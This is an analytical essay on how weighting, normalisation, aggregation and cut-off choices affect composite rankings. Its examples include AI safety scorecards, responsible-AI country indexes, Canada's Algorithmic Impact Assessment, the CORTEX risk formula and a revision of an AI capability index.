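xAI's average rank is 5.5, with a variance of 0.75. It averages 6th with equal weights and 5th with the other profile, so the variance between these averages is 0.25. The first-order index for weights is 0.25/0.75, or one third. By symmetry, keeping or dropping Current Harms also has a first-order index of one third. The remaining third is an interaction, because changing the weights changes xAI's rank only if Current Harms is kept. Each choice's total effect is its own third plus the interaction, or two thirds.

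The OECD applied the method to the Technology Achievement Index. Each run of its first simulation randomly selected a normalisation method, a weighting method, which expert's weights to use, an aggregation formula, and which indicator, if any, to leave out. Across these runs, the 23 countries moved almost three places on average from their original ranks. The second simulation assumed that everyone had agreed to combine the indicators with a weighted average. It covered 72 countries and also varied how the builder filled in missing data. The table gives each choice's share of the variance in the average shift in rank.

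| Choice | First-order, formula varies | Total effect, formula varies | First-order, average only | Total effect, average only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation formula | 24.5% | 42.5% | | |
| Indicator left out | 14.8% | 43.5% | 13.5% | 21.4% |
| Expert | 6.8% | 40.2% | 20.2% | 59.2% |
| Weighting method | 3.8% | 32.7% | 21.2% | 62.3% |
| Normalisation | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Missing data | | | 0.1% | 0.5% |

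In the first simulation, the weighting method explains less than 4 per cent of the variance on its own (the first-order index) but almost a third when its interactions with other inputs are included. An auditor who looked only at the first-order index would wrongly conclude that the method hardly matters. Part of the interaction comes from the design of the test. The choice of expert has no effect when the simulation selects benefit of the doubt, one of the three methods, because that method calculates weights from the data.

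A builder who wants to reduce uncertainty should first try to settle the choice with the largest first-order index, which in the first simulation is the aggregation formula. The OECD found the ranking much more robust once the formula was fixed. A builder can stop testing a choice only if its total effect is close to zero, which here is true only of normalisation and missing data.

The results depend on which options the auditor includes. Adding an extreme formula to the list would increase the share of the variance attributed to the choice of formula and reduce the other choices' shares, even though the index had not changed. The auditor should therefore include only options that a competent builder might use, and publish them with the results. Computing power is rarely an obstacle. The OECD's procedure needs n(k + 2) recalculations for k choices, with n in the hundreds or thousands. For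 six choices and an n of 1,000, that is 8,000 recalculations, which a laptop can do quickly for an index of nine companies.

A test of the AI Safety Index's ranking should also vary the reviewers. If one of seven reviewers in a domain raised Alibaba Cloud's grade by a full point, such as from D to C, the company's overall score would rise by 1/42, or about 0.024. That is more than twice the published gap between Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. Outsiders can't run this test without the individual grades, but the Future of Life Institute could leave out one reviewer at a time, recompute the ranking, and publish each company's range of ranks without revealing anyone's grades.

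## What tests of published AI indexes have found

The auditors of the Global Index on Responsible AI recomputed its 2026 ranking of 135 countries in 47 ways. Builders of several other AI indexes have run smaller tests. Some of these rankings stayed stable because the data allowed little change, and others because the test hardly changed the weights.

### The audit of the Global Index on Responsible AI

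Adeleke and colleagues report that the auditors tested every combination of seven ways of normalising the indicators, three sets of weights and two formulas for combining the pillars, which makes 42 versions. The auditors also tested five rules that use only ranks. The three sets of weights were the published ones (60 per cent for AI policy, 10 for civil society engagement and 30 for enabling conditions), equal weights, and random weights within a range set in advance.

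| Versions | Number | Used for the published rank intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Linear normalisation, arithmetic mean | 15 | 13 for each country |
| Non-linear normalisation, arithmetic mean | 6 | None |
| Any normalisation, geometric mean | 21 | None |
| Rules that use only ranks | 5 | None |

Linear normalisations, such as min-max or z-scores, preserve the relative size of the gaps in the raw data, whereas non-linear ones, such as replacing each score with its percentile, do not.

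Ranks vary least at the top and bottom of the ranking. Norway's interval is 1 to 1 and South Sudan's is 135 to 135. The average interval widths for each fifth of the ranking, from top to bottom, are 7, 12, 13, 9 and 6 places. Under the linear models, 32.6 per cent of countries move five places or fewer and 65.2 per cent move ten or fewer. These shares match the widths of the published intervals almost exactly.

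Ranks change more easily in the middle partly because countries' scores are usually closer together there. If the 135 scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 points, there would be about 3.6 countries per point near the average, but only about 0.5 per point at two standard deviations above it. A 3-point change would then move a country about 11 places in the middle and one or two near the top.

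Crowding doesn't explain why some countries can move much further in one direction than the other.

| Country | Published rank | Interval | Places it could gain | Places it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 42 | 40 to 72 | 2 | 30 |
| Pakistan | 51 | 50 to 71 | 1 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 55 | 55 to 69 | 0 | 14 |
| Saudi Arabia | 67 | 67 to 81 | 0 | 14 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48 to 79 | 29 | 2 |
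| Argentina | 65 | 51 to 65 | 14 | 0 |
| Switzerland | 19 | 7 to 19 | 12 | 0 |
| Japan | 24 | 15 to 24 | 9 | 0 |

The pillar weights probably explain much of this pattern. Equal weighting cuts the weight on AI policy from 60 to 33 per cent and raises the weight on civil society engagement from 10 to 33 per cent. This lowers the score of a country whose government has written many AI policies but where independent groups have little say. Suppose country P scores 60 for AI policy, 5 for civil society engagement and 60 for enabling conditions, while country Q scores 40, 80 and 70. P leads by 54.5 to 53 under the published weights, but Q leads by 63.3 to 41.7 under equal weights. If this explanation is right, the published weights favour countries with strong AI policy over those with strong civil society engagement, which the width of an interval alone doesn't show.

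#### Which choices moved the ranks

The auditors also ranked the choices by how much they change the published ranking. Linear normalisation has the least effect, followed by weights. Equal weights change the ranking more than random weights do, because the random weights stay closer to the published ones. Rules that use only ranks, such as Borda, have a larger effect, and the Copeland rule and geometric means have the largest.

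Geometric means have their largest effect when combined with equal weights. Equal weights alone lower Country P's score by 12.8 points, and the auditors' version of the geometric mean alone lowers it by 1.9. Together they lower it by 17.2, more than the sum of the two, because equal weights give more weight to P's very low civil society score in a formula that penalises low scores.

Low and zero scores are common in the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), where the average score is about 35 out of 100. AI literacy is an active policy area in 106 countries, but only 39 countries protect workers and 28 have set up independent oversight bodies. A government can therefore score well on a popular subject and zero on a neglected one.

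#### What the published intervals leave out

The published intervals use only 15 of the 47 versions, and they omit each country's highest and lowest rank among those 15. The 32 excluded versions include every geometric mean and every rule based on ranks. Adeleke and colleagues say that the linear versions are easier to interpret and closer to the index's own method. They also argue that averaging suits a field in which most policies are new and scores are uneven.

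This is a fair reason for readers who accept that strong results on one pillar may make up for weak ones on another. For them, the intervals show how far a country's rank could move if the builders had normalised or weighted the data differently. But a builder who rejects that compensation would choose a geometric mean, which changes the ranking most, so excluding it makes the ranks look more certain than they are. The zeros don't justify the exclusion either, since the auditors had already reduced their effect by adding 50 to every pillar score.

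Dropping the two extreme ranks matters less. Five of the 15 linear versions use equal weights, so if a country falls in all five, at least four of those ranks remain in its interval. The audit calls the result a confidence interval, but the 13 versions are not a random sample of all reasonable methods, so the interval has no probability attached. Publishing a second interval that covers all 47 versions would show how much the result depends on accepting an average.

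Adeleke and colleagues describe the audit as independent. But Adams and colleagues thank one of the methodology's authors for a statistical review of the index, so the auditors may have been close to the project.

The team hopes to give civil society engagement more weight once the data on it improve. If the pillar weights do explain the lopsided intervals, that change could move South Africa up and China down even if neither country changes its conduct.

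### Easy tests and hard ones

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) looks far more stable. It scores 31 jurisdictions on how well they could respond if AI systems turned out to be sentient (able to feel pleasure or suffering). The policy environment and the readiness of professions such as law and medicine each get 20 per cent of the weight, and four other categories get 15 per cent each. When Rost weighted all six equally, the new ranking correlated at 0.995 with the original.

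This result is weak evidence, because the two sets of weights are almost the same. Switching to equal weights moves only 6.7 percentage points of the total weight. An auditor can check in advance how demanding such a test is by asking how similar the scores would be if the components had nothing in common. For uncorrelated components with equal spreads, the correlation between scores with weights w and scores with weights v is

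Σ w_k v_k / √(Σ w_k² × Σ v_k²)

For Rost's equal-weights test, this gives 0.99, so the ranking would probably have passed even if the six categories were unrelated.

| Test | Share of weight moved | Correlation of scores if components were unrelated | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Readiness Index, equal weights | 6.7 points | 0.99 | Rank correlation 0.995 |
| Sentience Readiness Index, two categories at 30% and four at 10% | 30 points | 0.83 | Rank correlation 0.957 |
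| Global Index on Responsible AI, equal pillar weights | 26.7 points | 0.85 | Included in the rank intervals |

Rost's second test is much harder, giving 30 per cent of the weight each to the research environment and to adaptive capacity, which covers how flexibly institutions handle new problems. The correlation of 0.957 is well above the 0.83 expected from unrelated categories, so the ranking is somewhat robust. The categories overlap a great deal, and their first principal component explains 70.7 per cent of their variance.

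Rost reports that the United Kingdom and the European Union kept the top two places under every set of weights, but the test favoured them by moving weight to two categories where both score 70 or more. If institutional engagement, which covers dedicated bodies and funded programmes, gets half the weight and the other five categories get 10 per cent each, the United States comes first on the published category scores with 45.0, the United Kingdom third with 43.5, and the European Union fifth with 38.5.

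Rost also tried a geometric mean. The new ranking correlated at 0.982 with the original, and jurisdictions moved 1.13 places on average. Italy, which scores only 5 in two categories, dropped from 24th to 29th. Using a geometric mean changed the ranking much less here than in the responsible AI index, perhaps because no jurisdiction in this index scores zero in any category.

#### Small changes in weights

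Barr's test of the AI Transformation Gap Index was somewhat harder than the paper's main text suggests. According to the supplement, each weight could move by up to 0.05, not by 5 per cent, so a weight of 0.20 could vary from 0.15 to 0.25. The supplement also shows that the test covered five industries, not nine.

The draws cover only weights close to Barr's own. For example, freedom from regulatory friction has a weight of 0.15, and no draw doubles it. A test like this can show only that the ranking holds up under small errors in the weights, such as using 0.20 when 0.23 would be better.

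Barr reports an average shift of 0.19 places and no pair of industries swapping in more than 5 per cent of draws. These results conflict, and the supplement doesn't resolve the conflict. Its formula averages each industry's rank over the draws and compares that average with the original rank. With five industries, the top one can fall behind each of the other four in at most 5 per cent of draws, so its average rank can drop by at most 0.2. With the same limit on every pair, the mean shift across all five industries can be at most 0.12, so at least one of the published figures, or the formula, must be wrong.

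#### A ranking that moved a lot

*Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (2026) applied a much harder test to its ranking. It turns UNICEF's guidance on AI and children into a list of requirements and ranks them by the size of the gap in four areas: evidence, mechanisms, governance and indicators. The test replaced the original equal weights with 5,000 random sets drawn from all possible weights. On average, each set shifted 32 percentage points of weight from some areas to others.

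Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair in two rankings, averaged 0.56. This means that about 22 per cent of pairs switched order in a typical draw, ignoring ties. In the worst 5 per cent of draws, τ was 0.29 or less, so more than a third of pairs switched order.

The paper calls this at least moderate stability, which seems generous. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a τ of 0.56 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77. Four unrelated components with typically uneven weights would give about 0.79. The ranking was therefore no more stable than we would expect if the four gaps were largely unrelated. Anyone using the ranking to decide which requirement to fix first would need to justify the weights.

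The OECD has also tested its OECD.AI Index, which measures how countries implement its AI principles. The technical paper on the index (OECD, 2026) covers checks of reliability and sensitivity, according to Ukraine's national repository of academic texts (НРАТ, 2026). The repository also mentions considerable differences between the index's components, which would allow the choice of weights to affect scores more.

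### How much weights matter beside other choices

Errors in the underlying scores can move a ranking more than the weights do. Language models produced the first scores for the Sentience Readiness Index, and reviewers then revised them. For the 15 jurisdictions with at least three scoring runs, the standard deviation between runs averaged 4.39 points. The Netherlands' score ranged from 30.4 to 50.3. If the other jurisdictions kept their published scores, the Netherlands would rank 19th with the lower score and first with the higher one. Switching to equal weights would raise its score by less than 2 points.

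Rost therefore advises readers to treat small differences in rank as only indicative. Eleven jurisdictions, from Austria in 9th place to the Netherlands in 19th, score within 7 points of one another. If the errors are independent, the difference between two jurisdictions' scores has a standard deviation of about 6.2 points, so scoring noise alone could reorder much of that group.

The AI Transformation Gap Index has a similar problem. Two sets of analyst scores for seven companies had a τ of 0.82 on the three most objective dimensions and 0.68 on two that need more interpretation. This means the two sets put about 9 and 16 per cent of company pairs in opposite orders. Both figures are above the 5 per cent limit in Barr's test of the weights, though the comparison is rough because Barr's test covers industries rather than companies.

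Barr also converts each company's gap into an estimate of financial return. In the worked example of one bank, the earnings multiple used to value the company explains 50 per cent of the variance in this estimate, and the assumed share of possible gains that the company captures explains another 44 per cent. The gap score explains less than 1 per cent, so even a large change in its weights would hardly affect the estimate.

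The choice of units can also affect rankings. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* ranks the United States first by a wide margin, but smaller countries such as Singapore do much better when the indicators are calculated per person. The per-person version measures a country's AI activity relative to its size rather than its total activity.

#### Disagreement between indexes

Indexes from different publishers disagree far more than most reweighted versions of a single index. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compared five indexes of countries' AI or digital development and found an average correlation of 0.47. Adding the AGILE Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI lowered the average to 0.33.

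| Pair of indexes | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and International Monetary Fund | 0.93 |
| Tortoise Media and Stanford | 0.88 |
| AGILE Index and Oxford Insights | 0.50 |
| Tortoise Media and OECD Going Digital | 0.05 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford | −0.44 |

Much of this disagreement arises because the indexes measure different things. Stanford's index measures AI activity and the responsible AI index measures protection of rights, so a country can reasonably rank high on one and low on the other. Estonia is 5th in the International Monetary Fund's index, which measures whether a society could adapt to AI, and 32nd in Tortoise Media's, where start-ups and commercial research raise a country's score.

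Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the indexes cover different numbers of countries. Levy Yeyati reports that India's ranks differ by 61 places across the indexes, but the Stanford index covers only 36 countries and the Oxford one covers 183. A country ranked 30th of 36 in one index and 90th of 180 in another would have ranks that differ by 60 places, even though 90th of 180 is the better relative position.

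Publishers disagree even when they address the same subject. Six of the seven indexes have a sub-score for innovation or research, and these correlate at only 0.58 on average. Differences in indicators, data sources and dates can explain this, as can any weights used within the sub-scores. The weights given to broad themes are not a possible cause, because each sub-score covers a single theme.

#### Separating scope, measurement and weights

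Research on corporate sustainability ratings offers a way to separate these causes. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon (2022) compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance performance. They attributed about 56 per cent of the disagreement to measurement (agencies scoring a company differently on the same topic), 38 per cent to scope (agencies covering different topics) and 6 per cent to weights.

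They first sorted all the agencies' indicators into a shared list of categories and calculated each agency's score for every category. Next, they used regression to estimate the weights that best reproduced each agency's overall ratings. They could then split the gap between agencies A and B into three parts:

- Scope is the contribution of categories that only A covers, minus the contribution of those that only B covers.
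- Measurement is Σ w*_k (a_k − b_k), where a_k and b_k are the two agencies' scores on a shared category and w*_k is a common weight.
- Weights account for the rest, Σ (w^A_k − w*_k) a_k − Σ (w^B_k − w*_k) b_k.

In a hypothetical example, two raters score an AI company in points above or below the average company. Rater A also covers transparency, which rater B leaves out.

| | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight | Common weight |
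|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | +20 | 0.5 | +5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Governance | −10 | 0.3 | −20 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Transparency | +15 | 0.2 | Not covered | 0 | |

A's overall score is +10 and B's is −5, a gap of 15 points. Transparency contributes 15 × 0.2 = 3 points through scope. Measurement contributes 0.55 × 15 + 0.35 × 10 = 11.75 points, and the different weights contribute 0.25. The raters disagree mainly because they scored the same company's security and governance differently.

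The 6 per cent figure can't simply be applied to AI scorecards. It is an average over many companies rated by one group of agencies, and it helps explain why publishers disagree with one another, not whether one publisher's ranking would change under different weights. If an index is the only one of its kind, there is no disagreement between publishers to analyse, but the choice of weights could still decide who ranks first.

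Leaving out a topic has the same effect on a total as giving it a weight of zero. If one scorecard covers existential safety and another omits it, Berg and colleagues' method counts the difference as scope, but the cause may be a disagreement about priorities. The 38 per cent they attribute to scope therefore probably includes some choices that many people would call weighting.

The method can still help explain why two AI scorecards disagree about a particular pair of companies. SaferAI's scorecard puts Meta just above Google DeepMind. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Google DeepMind scores at least as high as Meta in every domain and higher in at least one, so no positive weights on those domains could reproduce SaferAI's order. But raising the weight of risk treatment in SaferAI's scorecard from 25 per cent to more than about 32 per cent would put Google DeepMind ahead,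 and the two scorecards would then agree on this pair.

### When weights matter most

Weights matter most when two subjects have nearly equal totals, when their profiles are uneven, and when the components are only weakly correlated. A simple inequality connects these conditions. Let L be the leader's overall lead, d_k its lead on component k, and d̄ the plain average of those component leads. If δ_k is the change in the weight on component k, and the changes add up to zero, the order can reverse only if

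√(Σ δ_k²) > L / √(Σ (d_k − d̄)²)

The left side measures how much the weights change. A small overall lead makes the right side smaller, so a smaller change in the weights can be enough to reverse the order. Uneven component leads have the same effect because they make the denominator larger. When components are strongly correlated, a subject that leads on one usually leads on the others by a similar amount, so the denominator stays small and the order is harder to reverse.

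A small change in weights can reverse the order of Australia and Canada in the Sentience Readiness Index. Australia's overall lead, calculated from the published category scores, is only 0.75 points, but it is 10 points ahead on policy and 9 behind on institutional engagement. Moving 4 percentage points of weight from policy to institutional engagement reduces Australia's lead by 0.04 × 19 = 0.76 points, just enough to put Canada ahead. The order of Z.ai and xAI, the easiest pair to reverse in the AI Safety Index, is fragile for the same reasons.

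The United Kingdom and the European Union also have close overall scores, 49.00 and 46.75, but their profiles are almost identical. In the published table, the United Kingdom scores 10 points higher on institutional engagement and the same on the other five categories. No set of positive weights can therefore reverse their order, although errors in the scores could.

An auditor can use these conditions to decide what to fix first. For Australia and Canada, better scoring should come before a debate about weights, because a typical scoring error is many times larger than the gap between their scores. If the wide interval around China's rank on the responsible AI index comes mainly from the weight on civil society engagement, more accurate data on China's AI policies would do little to narrow it. The index's builders would instead have to decide how much civil society engagement should count,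 or publish China's rank under more than one weight.

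## Turning a score into a grade, a risk tier or a published rank

Publishers often convert a composite score into a letter grade, a risk tier or a rank. Grades and tiers depend on cut-offs, so a change in the weights can move a subject into a different grade or tier even if no ranks change.

In the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Anthropic scored 2.66, just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-, and OpenAI scored 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. Moving 3 percentage points of weight from Existential Safety to Information Sharing, where both companies do much better, would raise each company by one grade and leave them first and second. Anthropic would gain at least 0.048 points and OpenAI at least 0.03, even allowing for the rounding of their domain grades.

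An auditor can calculate the weight at which a subject crosses a cut-off. Let c be the cut-off, d the subject's score on component k, and D its weighted average on the other components. The subject reaches the cut-off when the weight on component k is

w* = (c − D) / (d − D)

A system that scores 60 on impact and averages 38 on the other components crosses a cut-off of 50 once impact has more than 54.5 per cent of the weight. Its tier can change even if it dominates another system, because tiers depend on fixed cut-offs rather than on comparisons between systems. A system keeps its tier under all weights only if every component score lies within that tier's limits.

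### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that places a federal department's system in a tier, and the department's duties depend on that tier. The department completes the questionnaire when it starts designing the system and again before putting it into use, then publishes the final result. The department's answers to the 65 risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says it weighted each question by the risk involved, but it does not give reasons for the individual weights.

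We can read the weights of the six risk areas from their maximum points. The weights were quite different in an earlier version, for which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat listed 51 risk questions and 126 points.

| Risk area | Earlier maximum | Implied weight | Current maximum | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 27 | 21.4% | 22 | 13.0% |
| System | 0 | 0% | 17 | 10.1% |
| Algorithm | 6 | 4.8% | 15 | 8.9% |
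| Decision | 7 | 5.6% | 8 | 4.7% |
| Impact | 42 | 33.3% | 52 | 30.8% |
| Data | 44 | 34.9% | 55 | 32.5% |

According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, an update in June 2025 added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts. Between the two versions in the table, the system and algorithm areas together rose from 5 to 19 per cent of the points. The impact area gained 10 points, but its share fell because the total grew faster.

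These shifts can change a system's level. Suppose a hypothetical system earns 80 per cent of the points for system and algorithm, 60 per cent for impact, 50 per cent for decision and data, and 20 per cent for project. It would score 48 per cent with the earlier weights and 55 per cent with the current ones, which would move it from Level II to Level III.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
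|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human | A human |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
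| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The duties in the table come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government amended in 2025. Departments can also meet the peer review duty by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The step from Level II to Level III is the most demanding, because at Level III a human must make the final decision.

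The impact questions alone can't raise a system above Level II, or "moderate impact". A system with the maximum 52 points for impact and none for anything else would score 31 per cent, which falls in that level. In practice a system with such severe effects would earn points in other areas too, but it would need about 34 of them to reach Level III. Compensation is undesirable here because low scores for data or algorithms offset a very high score for harm.

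#### The deduction for mitigation

A department can lower its score by taking measures against the risks, which earn it mitigation points. If it earns at least 80 per cent of the 77 points, it deducts 15 per cent from the raw impact score; otherwise it deducts nothing.

The invented system has about 93 raw points, or 55 per cent. With 61 mitigation points, just under 80 per cent, it stays in Level III. With 62, the deduction lowers its score to 79 points, or 47 per cent, which puts it in Level II. One mitigation point therefore determines whether a human must make the final decision. The deduction can change the level only for systems just above a boundary, such as those with raw scores from just over 50 to about 59 per cent.

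Consultations account for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department that consulted nobody could still earn the deduction if it got 62 of the 67 points for other measures, such as audit trails and privacy safeguards.

#### Two models for the same programme

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that sorted a backlog of old employment insurance claims. The model predicted whether recalculating each claim would change the benefit, so that staff could close the claims where it wouldn't. It scored 27 points under version 0.9.1 of the questionnaire, which put it in Level II. The department therefore had to arrange a peer review, notify clients and document the system for its staff.

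Employment and Social Development Canada assessed a similar model under version 0.10.0. That model scored 30 points but fell into Level I, which carries none of those duties.

The department had changed some of its answers. It no longer described the area as one of intense public scrutiny, which removed 3 points, and it described the automation as partial, which removed 1 more. It also reported a connection to other IT systems, which added 4. These changes cancel out, and the 3 extra points come from two questions that were not in the older form. The lower level therefore probably results from a higher maximum score. If both versions put the boundary at 25 per cent, the maximum must have been below 108 points in the first and at least about 118 in the second.

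### Adding governance to harm

*CORTEX* proposes a risk score from 0 to 1 for 29 kinds of failure in AI systems, such as poisoned training data or leaks of personal information. The default formula is

S = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

U combines likelihood and impact. C is the sensitivity of the context, G is governance, T is the technical surface (how exposed or unstable the model is), E is environmental exposure, such as public access, and R is the risk that remains after safeguards. Scores below 0.30 count as minimal, from 0.30 as low, from 0.50 as moderate, from 0.70 as high and from 0.85 as critical.

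In the main example, a general-purpose chatbot, all 29 failures share the same values for C, G, T, E and R, which add 0.4375 to every score. The ranking therefore depends only on U, and no positive weights can change it. The tiers are less stable, because six failures, including false outputs and leaked models, score 0.705, just above the 0.70 cutoff. The chatbot has 0.75 for governance and 0.60 for residual risk, so moving just over 3 percentage points of weight from governance to residual risk would take all six below the cutoff.

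CORTEX's developers ran simulations that varied the inputs but kept the weights fixed. The scores for the ten failures they report had standard deviations of 0.011 to 0.015. If the six failures at 0.705 vary similarly, each would fall below the cut-off in roughly a third of the draws.

#### Whether the sum makes sense

The developers describe their weights as a balanced profile for general-purpose systems that face the public but aren't safety-critical. They gave likelihood and impact the largest weight to keep severity dominant, and gave governance and residual risk substantial weights to account for failed controls and regulatory scrutiny. These are reasons to consider all six factors, but they don't explain why the factors should be added together.

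A failure that never happens has an expected harm of zero, however sensitive the context. In the chatbot example, two failures have a likelihood of 0 and still score 0.438, which counts as low rather than minimal risk. With the default values for a diagnostic assistant in healthcare, a failure with zero likelihood would score 0.56, a moderate risk. The chatbot's most likely and most damaging failure scores 0.770, and 57 per cent of that comes from the five other factors. No failure of the chatbot can reach the minimal or the critical tier.

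Better governance can also raise a risk score, because the developers assign a higher G to systems under stricter oversight, and a higher G increases the score. Under the international standard for AI management, a company with documented procedures might get 0.75, and 0.90 once outside auditors have checked them. Passing the audit would add 0.15 × 0.15, or 0.0225, to every risk score. The score for supply-chain attacks on the chatbot would rise from 0.682 to 0.705, making them a high risk even though the company's governance had improved.

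The context factor already covers how seriously regulators take a use of AI. The developers may intend G to show this too, which would make a higher value sensible. For systems under the European Union's AI Act, C and G have identical ranges in each of the Act's tiers, so one legal classification sets the ranges of both factors, which together carry 30 per cent of the weight.

The formula for U also works against its stated purpose. The developers want combinations of high likelihood and high impact to raise the score disproportionately. With likelihood L and impact I on scales from 0 to 5, the published values follow

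U = 1 − e^(−3LI/25)

This curve is steepest where L × I is low. Raising L × I from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04.

An organisation could still use the total to decide roughly what to review first, since a heavily regulated system may deserve attention even when failures are unlikely. But the total does not work as an estimate of harm. For that, the builder could adjust the likelihood and impact for context, exposure and safeguards, or multiply U by the other factors so that zero likelihood gives zero risk.

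### Estimating expected loss

A builder who wants a measure of harm can estimate the expected loss directly:

expected loss = Σ_i p_i × s_i

Here p_i is the expected number of events of type i in a year and s_i is the average loss from one of them. Multiplying them gives an expected loss in a unit such as dollars a year, so nobody has to choose how much weight to give likelihood relative to impact.

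The Canadian benefits model shows how such an estimate could start. Employment and Social Development Canada put the model's accuracy at 90 per cent for claims with no change. It estimated that a claimant whom the model wrongly denied a higher benefit would lose a median of 300 dollars and a mean of 900. If one in ten of the claims the model closes should have changed, and half of those changes would have raised the benefit, the expected loss is 0.05 × 900, or 45 dollars per closed claim. That is 4.5 million dollars for 100,000 claims. The department rated the impact on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", which earned 1 point.

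Calculating the total loss requires the average loss and the number of claims. Using the median loss of 300 dollars would give a total of 1.5 million dollars, which is too low because a few large losses raise the average above the median. A score for the severity of a single decision leaves out the number of claims.

Rare disasters are much harder to estimate. Suppose one system has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a loss of 50 million dollars, and another has a 90 per cent chance of causing a loss of 40,000. Their expected losses are 50,000 and 36,000 dollars a year, so the first is worse, but the order reverses if the chance of the large loss is below 0.072 per cent. If n system-years pass without an event, the yearly rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.072 per cent would therefore take about 4,200 years of operation without a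 disaster, added up across all comparable systems.

Incident records alone aren't enough to calculate these rates. CORTEX bases its likelihood scores on how often each type of failure appears in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 events. To turn those counts into rates, an analyst would also need to know how many systems were in use, for how long, and what share of incidents was reported. To estimate severity, the analyst would need records of actual losses, including the large ones. To estimate how much a safeguard reduces risk, the analyst would need to compare similar systems with and without it.

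Estimating expected loss also reintroduces weights in another form. Lost benefits can be measured in dollars, but somebody has to decide how many dollars a wrongful arrest or a death should count for. The sum also ignores who bears the loss. An average loss of 45 dollars per claim can mean that one claimant in twenty loses 900 dollars. Expected loss therefore suits frequent, measurable harms such as payment errors. For catastrophes, the probabilities would rest on expert judgement, and an error in them could matter as much as an error in a weight.

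### Publishing the result

The OECD wants readers to use its OECD.AI Index to find countries' relative strengths and areas for improvement, taking each country's circumstances and priorities into account. It doesn't intend the index as a country ranking, or as an absolute measure of how far a country has followed the OECD's AI principles. Its website accordingly has separate pages for the five components and for individual countries. However, the OECD also offers the index for comparing countries, and anyone with the total scores can sort them. A publisher can make a ranking less likely by leading with the component scores and listing countries alphabetically.

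Component scores also give readers information that the total leaves out. Qin and colleagues argue that no single measure of safety captures how well people can govern a robot, which might complete its task while breaking a rule or leaving an incomplete record. A total can still be useful for a quick comparison if its components are printed beside it.

If other defensible weights would reverse the order of several subjects, a publisher can put them in one band instead of ranking each one. For example, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI and DeepSeek could share a band from fifth to eighth in the AI Safety Index. These bands are safer than fixed cut-offs because their edges fall only between subjects whose order is the same under all defensible weights. They give readers less detail, so the publisher should also print each subject's score and rank interval.

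Readers also need a reason for each weight beyond the fact that experts chose it. The Global Index on Responsible AI explains why it gives civil society engagement a low weight of 10 per cent, so readers can judge whether the reasons justify it.

Outsiders can recompute a score only if the publisher releases the unrounded component scores. The Future of Life Institute publishes only letter grades for its domains. Publishing domain scores to two decimal places would let outsiders reproduce the ranking of companies with close scores without revealing any reviewer's grades.

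Publishing some test data would spoil the test, because developers could train their models on it. In Artificial Analysis's (2026) Intelligence Index, which compares the capabilities of language models, tests with private questions or answers now carry 60 per cent of the weight. Outsiders can still change the weights and recompute the index from the published test results, but they have to trust Artificial Analysis and the test makers for the results themselves.

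### When the method changes

A new edition of an index can change the results even if nothing else has changed. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its Intelligence Index. It added two tests, one of coding and one of scientific research, replaced three with harder or cleaner versions, and removed three others. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the new weights as 25 per cent each for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, split among nine tests.

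The best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, leads the new index with 58. The best open-weight model (one whose trained files anyone can download) is Kimi K3.1 Pro with 46, although its developer had not yet released the weights at the time. The lead is therefore 12 points, compared with 3 in the previous version. Among models that people could already download, the best was 26 points behind Claude, so the definition of "open-weight" made a larger difference than the revision.

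To separate a change of method from a change in the world, a publisher needs to calculate the new year's results with the old method as well. Let G be the lead, with the version and the date in brackets:

G(new, t₁) − G(old, t₀) = [G(new, t₁) − G(old, t₁)] + [G(old, t₁) − G(old, t₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of the method and the second is the change in the models. If the lead had been 3 points last year and 5 this year under the old method, and 12 this year under the new one, the method would account for 7 points of the increase and the models for 2. If the 3 and the 12 that Artificial Analysis reports cover the same models at the same date, the second bracket is zero and the whole 9-point increase comes from the method. A graph joining the two figures would then wrongly show open-weight models falling behind.

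The published results also show which tests produce the new lead, assuming that the index averages the percentages as they stand.

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (new) | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond (replacement) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (new) | 15% | 46% | 28% at most | 2.7 points or more |
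| CritPt v2 (replacement) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

These four tests have half the weight but account for at least 11 of the 12 points, and the two new ones alone contribute more than 6. The larger lead can still be correct, because harder tests can reveal a difference that easier ones hid. It is a better measurement of the models at one date, but it isn't evidence of a trend.

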